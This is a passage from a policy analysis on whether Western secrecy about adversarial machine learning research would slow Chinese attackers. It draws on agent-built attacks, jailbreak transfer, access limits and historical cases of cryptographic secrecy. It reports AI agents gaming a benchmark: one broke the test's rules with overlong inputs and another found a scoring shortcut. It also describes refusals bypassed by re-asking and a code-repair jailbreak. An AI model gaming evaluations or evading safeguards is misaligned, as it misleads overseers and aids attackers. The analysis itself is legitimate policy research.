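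The researchers measured this reliance by giving two agents only GCG instead of the full library. Claude's best loss during development rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents still had internet access, and Claude used it to find a later published method, so cutting off all published methods might have raised the losses further. Nobody ran this test with Kimi.

Claude's result without the library was much worse, but it still beat the best published method in its original form, which scored 3.78 on the same texts. Automatic tuning lowered that method's score to 1.70. Claude had started from a method published in 2023 and what it could find online, and it roughly matched about three years of human improvements. This suggests that withholding a few years of refinements would hinder a rival with good agents less than it once would have.

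The agents also needed supervision. When Claude ran out of real improvements in one run, its later attempts raised their scores by breaking the rules of the test, such as by using longer inputs than the task allowed. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that produced excellent scores without a useful attack. China has plenty of researchers who could catch such problems, but a poorer state or a criminal gang might not have them.

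All of this work was on white-box attacks with a clear numerical score, which suits an agent that improves by trial and error. Agents did less well in AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 test by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that *Claudini* describes. Agents had to break 75 published defences for image classifiers. The best agents broke 75 percent of those built as exercises, but only 21 percent of those taken from real research. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the 21 percent figure is probably out of date.

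### Known attacks and future ones

For attacks already in print, it no longer matters whether Chinese researchers could have found them alone, because no Western law can take that knowledge back. Chinese researchers have the gradient-sign method, GCG and the results on fine-tuning, and they wrote some of the most useful extensions themselves. Their agents can use the same library that Claude did.

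The answer is less certain for future findings and depends on the kind of finding. Chinese groups would probably come up with most refinements of known methods quickly, because they already produce many and agents are making that work easier. If they could get access to new products, they would probably also spot many of the weaknesses soon after release, as they did in 2023.

A restriction would be most likely to work on an idea that opens a new line of attack, such as the gradient-sign method or GCG, both of which came from the United States. There is not yet evidence that AI agents can reliably produce such ideas. Even an idea like this might not stay secret, since two groups each found gradient attacks on neural networks in 2013, when far fewer people worked in the field and China had little part in it.

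The evidence from 2023 would also become less relevant the longer a restriction lasted. The groups that made the same discoveries that year had started from the same recent papers. After five or ten years of Western secrecy, Chinese and Western groups would no longer be starting from the same papers, and Chinese researchers might find different attacks.

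## What could a Western restriction still keep from China?

A Western restriction could probably still keep China from learning about weaknesses in particular systems that outsiders can't examine and, for a while, ideas that Chinese researchers haven't yet had. It would withhold much less about general methods, because Chinese researchers can study strong Chinese models from the inside. Governments and companies can already keep their most sensitive findings secret, so the value of a new publication rule depends on what it would add.

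### Research inside closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models private, so almost nobody outside these companies can make a white-box attack on those models. The companies' staff can see how a model reacts internally to a hostile request. They can also study the *classifiers*, separate models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers. If they published a weakness they found this way, an attacker in China would learn something that research on other models might never reveal.

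Attackers have much to gain from getting past these safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's most capable models lost little of their ability when jailbroken.

Chinese researchers have domestic models whose internals they can study. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and parameters, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimates that the model was about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

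Other estimates are similar. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a running collection of results from the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind at hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability. The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

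These figures compare ability, which matters less to an attacker than how closely two models resemble each other, because attacks transfer best between similar models. A Chinese model could match last winter's Claude at hacking and still have quite different weak points. A company can also surround its model with defences that a downloaded model lacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks, and a policy of keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Someone practising on GLM-5.2 on their own computer doesn't encounter either of these measures.

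The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a visit in July 2026, cites two independent assessments that rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the hardest to jailbreak, Gemini and Grok as easier, and Chinese models as easier still. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but the assessments came from FAR.AI and from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. JailBound's transferred jailbreaks also did worst against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Chinese researchers who practise on Chinese models are therefore using the models that are easiest to jailbreak.

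Jailbreaks still transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier jailbreaks that carried over from open models to closed ones. It also shows a jailbreak built for a model with 70 billion parameters working on one with 125 million, and examines whether companies could use this transfer for defence by trying each request on a small model first. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak even for well-guarded models.

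Findings that depend on inside access to closed models may be hard for China to replace. But the companies that build these models already choose what to publish, and none has much reason to release a working attack on its own product. A government rule would matter only when a company wanted to publish something the government objected to.

### Unrepaired weaknesses in one system

A general paper on fooling image classifiers doesn't reveal which pattern will fool the recognition software on a particular American drone, and very few people can test that software. This is the strongest case for secrecy, because China's large research community can't help much without the software to test.

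Protecting military classifiers is a weaker reason to restrict open research, because university researchers rarely have access to one, and a government that gives them access can classify the results. A new rule might catch the cases in between, such as an academic finding a serious weakness in a commercial system that an army also uses.

Developers of ordinary software already have a routine for such cases. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). AI is making this partial secrecy less effective. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that an attacker can work out what was wrong by comparing the repaired software with the old version.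 This used to take scarce expertise. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, without the source code.

China has models that can do this too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Even less information may be enough. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public repair was available, when the developer knew only roughly what the flaw was about.

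If the same holds for weaknesses in AI models, removing the crucial details from a paper might protect very little. But outsiders cannot download a closed model as they can Firefox and its source code. The company repairs the model on its own servers, so attackers never receive the two versions they would need to compare. They can still try inputs and see whether the answers change, but that is slower and the company may notice. A hint about a closed model should therefore be less useful to an attacker than a hint about a browser.

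Secrecy also protects openly sold products less, because China looks for weaknesses in them itself. Chinese authorities issued a security warning about the AI agent OpenClaw within weeks of it becoming popular, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, by the company's own count. These flaws are in software rather than in AI models, but the skills overlap.

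### Interpretability

*Interpretability* researchers try to identify which parts of a model's internal activity represent which ideas and how those parts combine to produce an answer. An attacker who knew which parts make a model refuse a request could design inputs to suppress them, and a defender could monitor the same parts for signs of an attack.

Interpretability research developed largely in Western companies. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic efforts to understand all the pieces of a neural network, and admits that his own time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view. A restriction might therefore withhold more from China in interpretability than in adversarial machine learning as a whole, where China publishes the most.

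There seems to be no count of interpretability papers by country for 2025 and 2026. The field is large enough to need one. *Mechanist* (2026), a system that uses AI to search for explanations of how models work, draws on about 13,000 studies. The nearest substitute is a set of rough figures for safety research on advanced models in general. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese output of such research had reached 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. Its host guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produced between 50 and a few hundred. That guess is too wide to show how large the Western lead is, and the lead in interpretability could be larger or smaller.

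Individual projects show that Chinese researchers now do serious work in the area. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba released tools for studying several of its Qwen models. They are *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of simpler features:

*x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …*

Here *x* is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces, each *d* is the pattern for one feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes nearly all the *a*'s to zero, so only a few features explain any given *x*. Ideally each feature matches something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes.

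The Cognitive Revolution describes two Chinese papers from March 2026, one on the gap between what models say about moral questions and how they represent those questions internally, and the other on finding the circuits responsible for safe behaviour. It also describes a talk in Shanghai about storing dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model, so the operator can switch those parts off. The American company AE Studio and Anthropic published a very similar idea the same month. The host thought the Chinese team had reached the idea independently, but he could find no written version of the talk, and an American paper had introduced the basic technique in 2024.

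Other evidence from the same visit suggests that a restriction could still keep something from China. When Tsinghua opened a centre for AI safety in July, the research on display cited Western groups such as Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research as earlier work and inspiration. A large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and reports on them every day. People who follow Western research this closely would surely lose something if it were no longer published.

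China would probably lose the most by missing new Western ideas. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) found that China was ahead in emerging research areas across most fields, but that the United States kept an advantage in papers that anticipated where research would go next, particularly in AI.

Much of the existing Western work is easy to repeat. Anthropic published a method for comparing two models' internals and tested it on open-weight models, one of them Chinese. For example, Anthropic found a feature in a Meta model that controlled how readily the model produced claims of American superiority. The Chinese model lacked this feature. Chinese laboratories have the same models and can run the same comparison. They could also try the method on versions of an open-weight model from before and after a safety repair to see what changed.

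### Code, data and practical experience

A paper may explain how an attack works but leave out the code, the exact settings or the failed attempts. RAND's researchers could not reproduce some published attacks, so these omissions can prevent even a capable team from repeating the work. A government could exploit this by allowing papers but blocking the release of code and data.

Many researchers already release no code. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found code for 1,108 of the 2,260 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and for 1,005 of 1,923 at ACL, the main conference on language processing. A ban on releasing code would therefore affect about half of such papers. Chinese specialists would have to write the missing code themselves, and AI agents that can write and test attack programs are reducing the time that takes.

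Experience that nobody writes down is harder to replace. People pass it on by working together, so restricting exchange would affect it more than restricting papers would. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

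Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research could expose sensitive information, but they also cite residual networks as an example of how the West has gained. A team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced this design in 2015, and it made much deeper neural networks practical. Cutting such ties would keep some American experience from China, but it would also deprive the United States of Chinese experience.

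Experience with the largest models also depends on computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that a shortage makes experiments harder to run. American companies therefore probably know things about training and protecting very large models that Chinese companies can't afford the computing power to find out. This is a stronger argument for keeping defences secret than for keeping attacks secret, because many attacks, like those in *Claudini*, cost little to develop.

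### What a delay is worth

Secrecy can be useful even if China is certain to make the same discovery later. Suppose that a rival has a constant chance *p* of finding a particular weakness in any one year. The chance that it still doesn't know after *t* years is:

*(1 − p)ᵗ*

If the rival had a 20 percent chance of finding each weakness in a given year, the top of the range that Herr and colleagues estimated for software flaws, about half would still be unknown to it after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A general method that many laboratories were close to finding would stay secret for much less time. If the chance were 80 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rival would find half of such methods in about five months.

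A five-month delay may help if defenders use the time. AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", during which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair their own weaknesses. Z.ai evidently sees some value in a delay too. It held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

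Weaknesses in machine learning often have no complete fix, so waiting for a lasting one could take years. Secrecy can also slow the repair, because people can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard of.

The value of a delay also depends on how long the system stays in use. A company may replace a chatbot within months, so a short delay could outlast the model and prevent the attack entirely. Armies keep equipment much longer, so a delay helps them mainly if it covers a period of danger or if they can retrain the system before the delay ends.

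### North Korea, Iran and criminals

One of the better arguments for a restriction is that, even if it barely slowed China, it might still hinder North Korea, Iran or criminal gangs, which have fewer researchers to rediscover an attack.

Anyone cut off from Western papers could still read the Chinese ones. All 8,984 Chinese articles that ETO counts have an English title or abstract, so a reader who knows no Chinese could tell what each is about and use translation software on any written in Chinese. If the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Germany all stopped publishing, at least 69 percent of the world's articles would remain. A Western restriction would hold back only what Chinese and other researchers had not also found and published.

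If the West withheld a general method, a poorer rival would wait about as long as Chinese researchers took to find and publish it, which might be only months. The wait could be much longer for a weakness in one particular system, because Chinese researchers might never find it, and if their government did, it would probably keep it secret.

Criminals also seem to need tools more than papers. In the study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, phishers had fooled a detector by cropping and blurring images. Capable tools are now easy to get. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. In August 2026, Axios reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

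The tools are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others. In a separate set of hacking tasks, V4-Pro refused a few, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again.

These tools could, however, make papers more dangerous. A gang that couldn't use a technical paper in 2023 may now be able to give it to an agent and ask for a working program. If so, publishing a new method helps criminals more than it once did, and keeping it secret is more useful than the behaviour of past criminals suggests. But the same agents would turn a Chinese paper into a program just as easily.

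China could change this by limiting what its researchers and companies release. It introduced export controls on AI in 2026, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged in October that they would not end the release of open-weight models. If China also restricted publication, poorer rivals would lose both sources, but the Western restriction would no longer be unilateral.

### Limits on access to models

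Withholding a model keeps Chinese researchers from testing their ideas on it, even when they already have the ideas that withholding a paper would hide. The US government tried something close to this in June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from other users at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove,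 2026) reported on 1 July that the department had lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

The cause was apparently a jailbreak. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the examples it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. The government did not publish its order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out at the time. Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, links the government's closer oversight of new models to fears that military intelligence in China or Russia could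 misuse them. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Mayer Brown's description of the order covers models and their use but doesn't mention research papers. Anyone could still publish a jailbreak, but outsiders couldn't try one on Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. A ban on papers would have blocked publication but left researchers in China free to find the same jailbreak by experimenting, if they could access the model. Several discoveries in 2023 came soon after companies released new products, so limiting access to models could prevent some rediscoveries that limiting papers would not.

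American companies already try to keep Chinese users from accessing their models. OpenAI doesn't offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues studied how researchers get around these restrictions with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to Western models. They found 17 of these services in 187 academic papers, and most of the papers' authors worked in places where companies restrict access, such as China. Nearly two-thirds of the papers had passed peer review.

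These services often don't supply what they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 of the connections offered by three services, each supposedly to a named model, using a method that identifies a model from its answers. Eleven failed this check. One Google model answered about 84 percent of questions on a medical test correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 percent through the shadow services. The shadow services' scores for harmful answers were sometimes well below those of the real model and sometimes nearly twice as high.

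A researcher who tests jailbreaks through such a service could easily be misled, because an attack might seem to defeat GPT-5 when it had really defeated a cheaper model, or might fail for reasons unrelated to GPT-5's safeguards. This is some of the best evidence that a Western limit can hold back Chinese research, but the limit is on access to models, not on publication. An intelligence agency would be less affected than a university, since it could open accounts abroad and check that it had reached the real model.

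## What happened when one side withheld findings or limited exchange?

Secrecy has sometimes worked for years. In cryptography, IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a powerful code-breaking method secret from about 1974 until other researchers published it in 1990. Britain also kept a cryptographic discovery secret in the 1970s, but American academics made the same discovery within a few years. Limits on exchange with Chinese scientists have been much briefer. IEEE, an engineering society, imposed one in 2019, and NeurIPS imposed another in 2026. Both organizations backed down within about two weeks, after Chinese scientific bodies opposed them.

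These cases show what can happen after a restriction, but none involved adversarial machine learning, so the results in this field could differ.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. In RSA, the best-known system of this kind, the sender turns a message *m* into a coded message *c*, and the recipient turns it back:

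*c = mᵉ mod n*

*m = cᵈ mod n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The numbers *n* and *e* are public and *d* is secret. *n* is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who could work out those primes could calculate *d*.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. Two of his colleagues then found practical methods. GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997, long after American academics had published the same ideas.

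| Idea | GCHQ | First published by academics |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| The system now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of two to six years, but the agency seems to have made little use of the methods in that time. The academics had no help from GCHQ, which supports the claim that a capable group can do without a rival's papers. However, they were in an allied country, and it is apparently still unknown whether Soviet or Chinese cryptographers had the same ideas in those years. Public-key cryptography also protects messages, which many people wanted to do, whereas fewer people may be looking for any particular attack.

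The NSA was uneasy about the new academic work on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to IEEE to warn that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break US rules on arms exports. Hellman presented his group's work anyway. From 1981, researchers could send papers to the NSA for comment before publication, but the arrangement was voluntary and academic research in the field continued to grow.

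### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s, IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered a general way to attack ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*.

The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages, choosing each pair so that the two messages differ in a particular way. Ciphers of this type mix in the key with an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and marks the places where they differ. If *P* and *P′* are the two messages and *K* is the key, the key cancels out:

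*(P ⊕ K) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ K) = P ⊕ P′*

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the messages after this step without knowing the key. Later steps scramble that difference, but if they produce one particular new difference more often than chance would, the attacker can work out parts of the key from a large number of message pairs.

IBM designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis but didn't explain how. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the reason in 1994. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had decided that explaining the design would reveal the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and weaken America's lead in cryptography.

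Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the method in 1990. DES resisted it well. Their 1992 attack on the full cipher needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, so it had little practical use. FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced in 1987, was far easier to break.

This case counts against the futility argument. DES was one of the most closely studied ciphers in the world, and the secrecy about its design gave people a reason to look for hidden attacks, yet the method stayed unpublished for about 16 years. If outsiders had had a 20 percent chance each year of finding and publishing the method, the highest rate Herr and colleagues estimated for software flaws, the chance of it staying unpublished that long would have been only about 3 percent (0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.03).

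The lack of publication doesn't show that nobody else knew of the attack, though, because a Soviet cryptographer who found it would have kept it secret too. The Soviet cipher later known as GOST has 32 rounds of scrambling to DES's 16, which makes it harder to attack this way, but its designers could have added rounds out of caution. The weakness of FEAL suggests that its designers didn't know about the attack. Secrecy therefore probably worked against civilian experts abroad, but its effect on the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, is unknown.

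The secrecy left anyone who relied on a cipher like FEAL exposed to whoever knew the attack, including the NSA. It also kept IBM from explaining the design of DES, so some cryptographers spent years suspecting that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

Two differences make the case less encouraging for restricting adversarial machine learning research. IBM could strengthen DES before anyone used it, but developers of AI models often have no complete fix for an attack. Very few cryptographers also worked outside government in 1974, while thousands of people now publish on attacking AI models.

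### Codes that AI models have broken

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

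Anthropic published some of its cryptography research within about a week of withholding results about codes now in use. 中华网's *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that Anthropic had published four cryptography papers a few days earlier, all based on work by an internal model. One described a theoretical method by which a quantum computer could solve certain problems faster, including some that newer codes rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to those papers.

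In this case, defenders can use the delay, because secrecy only has to last until most important systems have moved to newer *post-quantum* standards. The US government has already approved these standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

It may not last that long, because the two companies made their discoveries independently, which suggests that others could too. They don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, though, and without the dates, outsiders can't tell how far apart the discoveries were. Any rival who reads the announcement also learns that there is something to find. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop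 adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies evidently see no contradiction between doing the research quickly and keeping the results secret.

The Chinese company MiniMax was already doing similar work. On 20 November, it reported that one of its unreleased models had broken several codes with no known practical attack. Their designers had entered them in US government competitions to choose new standards. One was Waterfall-256, a hash function, which gives every message a short fingerprint. It should be practically impossible to find two messages with the same fingerprint, but the model found a pair in 0.045 seconds. For another code, LOCKER, the model reduced the data needed for one calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, a factor of about 700 million.

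MiniMax's targets were candidates in past competitions, not the codes that protect the internet today, so its results don't show that it could find what the American companies found. But it used the same kind of tool for the same kind of search. It took the targets from CryptanalysisBench, a test that researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere published, so open Western research helped it measure its progress. MiniMax may also have found attacks that it didn't publish.

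China does not seem to have responded officially in the first day after the American announcement. 中华网 reported the announcement alongside MiniMax's results, which it described as a breakthrough by a Chinese model.

### NeurIPS's sanctions rule

The NeurIPS dispute was about whose papers the conference could review and publish, not about any particular finding. It began on 23 March 2026, when the conference published its handbook for the year. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the handbook ruled out providing "services", including peer review and publication, to people who represented sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a US government database that included dozens of Chinese organisations.

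Until then, NeurIPS had barred submissions only from organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, Baptista reported for Reuters. The US often uses that list against militants and drug traffickers. The new link also covered organisations under lighter restrictions, such as limits on buying American technology. Researchers were unsure how far the rule would stop people at these organisations from editing and reviewing papers as well as publishing them, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

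On Wednesday 25 March, the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it. Caixin named two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent who had turned down senior roles at the conference.

On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It said it would instead fund trips to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics' rights. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quotes CAST's complaint that NeurIPS had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges". CAST also said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers in its own funding programmes, but Reuters reported that it would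 still recognise a paper's academic impact if a Chinese academic society had evaluated it.

NeurIPS reversed the rule later that Friday. Its *Institutional Eligibility* now bars only Specially Designated Nationals and anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. Huawei and SMIC are on other American lists, so they can submit papers.

NeurIPS called the original rule a mistake and might have corrected it without a boycott. But it also had a lot to lose from one. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted for the 2025 conference. According to The Wire China, they found that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers and that Tsinghua had replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, an online analysis published the day after the reversal, argues that China had leverage over the conference.

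CAST kept its policy on NeurIPS 2026 papers after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because they feared that China would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. He added that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive.

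It is still hard to tell how many people stayed away from NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, because there seems to be no count yet of its Chinese papers. Some prominent Chinese researchers are taking part. Yisen Wang of Peking University is one of the people in charge of tutorials, and Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk on 8 December. Liu is the first person from a university or research institute in mainland China to give one at the main venue, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易).

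Other conferences are only a rough guide. Chinese papers dominated ICML, another leading machine learning conference, according to 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026), but researchers had submitted them before the dispute began. IJCAI, a general AI conference, is a more useful comparison because the CCF had lowered its official rating. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, reported that the lower rating did not reduce Chinese submissions, although visa problems kept many authors from attending. Chinese researchers evidently don't always follow the CCF, but a lower rating is a milder measure than a boycott.

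The dispute shows that Chinese institutions can retaliate quickly and that their retaliation can outlast the restriction that prompted it. It provides little evidence about whether a restriction would keep knowledge from China, because the rule would have kept some Chinese papers out of NeurIPS while still letting people in China read everyone else's.

### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers

In May 2019, the US government put Huawei on a list of companies that need special permission to receive American technology. IEEE, which publishes many of the main journals in computing and electronics, then told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers.

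IEEE's limit on reviewing by Huawei's staff was narrower than the limit NeurIPS announced. The staff could still submit papers, attend conferences and remain IEEE members. IEEE worried that sending them unpublished manuscripts to review might count as an export. Zhang Haixia, a Peking University professor, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the CCF suspended cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society. IEEE lifted the limit on 2 June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

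Both organisations had gone further than American law required. People who are unsure what a law forbids often avoid things it allows. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". He was careful about contact with Chinese colleagues even though he published all his work, and he said his university now found it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. A restriction on adversarial machine learning would probably cause similar overcaution, because nobody has clearly distinguished an attack from the test of a defence. Researchers might drop harmless projects to avoid a review.

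### China's own limits

China has also restricted its own researchers. Chinese teams used to do very well at Pwn2Own, a contest in Canada where hackers demonstrate new flaws in widely used software and the organisers report them to the software's makers to fix. The teams stopped coming in 2018 because the government no longer wanted its researchers to take such flaws to foreign contests.

Pwn2Own's payouts fell as soon as the Chinese teams stopped competing, from $833,000 for 51 flaws in 2017 to $267,000 for 12 in 2018. Their absence explains only part of the fall, since the 2017 contest was a larger anniversary event. By 2021 payouts had recovered to more than $1.2 million, still without the Chinese teams.

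In November 2018, Chinese companies started their own contest, the Tianfu Cup. A researcher won the first top prize with an attack that could take over an iPhone remotely. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese intelligence had used the attack against Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, before Apple repaired the flaw in January 2019. Before the withdrawal, Pwn2Own's organisers would probably have told Apple about the flaw straight away.

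The Chinese government doesn't seem to have applied the same policy to contests in adversarial machine learning. Tsinghua's team competed at DEF CON in Las Vegas a few months after Chinese hackers had stayed away from Pwn2Own, and several Chinese teams entered Singapore's contest in 2024. One possible reason is that those contests mostly used models set up for the contest, so the winners were not revealing flaws in products people relied on.

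A second limit took effect in September 2021. Companies that make software or hardware in China must report a security flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix ready. They may not release tools designed to exploit a flaw, or give details of an unpublished one to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

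Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba found Log4Shell, one of the most serious software flaws in years, in a free, very widely used program. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the government promptly. The punishment gave other Chinese companies a strong reason to report flaws to the state early.

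The ministry shares what it receives with other bodies, and Western researchers have traced some of that information to organisations connected with China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but hackers can also find or buy such flaws, and nobody outside China can tell how many of the ones they used came from the ministry.

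### Does the reporting rule cover AI models?

The 2021 rule covers security flaws in "network products", which include software and hardware. It doesn't mention AI models, but it almost certainly applies to ordinary programming errors in the software that runs a model, or in an AI agent such as OpenClaw. It is much less clear whether the rule covers jailbreaks, because they exploit behaviour the model learned in training rather than a specific mistake the maker can correct.

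Chinese researchers publish a great deal that a strict reading of the rule would forbid. Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua published attacks on commercial chatbots, including a Chinese one, two years after the rule took effect. Chinese groups have continued to publish jailbreaks since, apparently without punishment.

The state could apply the rule more strictly without passing a new law. If it did, a Chinese researcher who found a new weakness in Claude could still warn Anthropic, as the maker, but could not share unpublished details with any other Western company whose model had the same weakness. This would matter more for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because one attack often works on several companies' models.

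### What the West would lose

If China stopped publishing, Western researchers would lose access to new work from the country that produces the most. They have built directly on some Chinese research, as Sharma's team did with Tsinghua's attack in 2018.

If Chinese researchers withheld their findings, Western defenders would lose access to their ideas. They would also be unprepared for the attacks those researchers kept to themselves, because they test their models against published ones. Western governments would know less about China's abilities, since much of what outsiders know about them comes from papers and contests.

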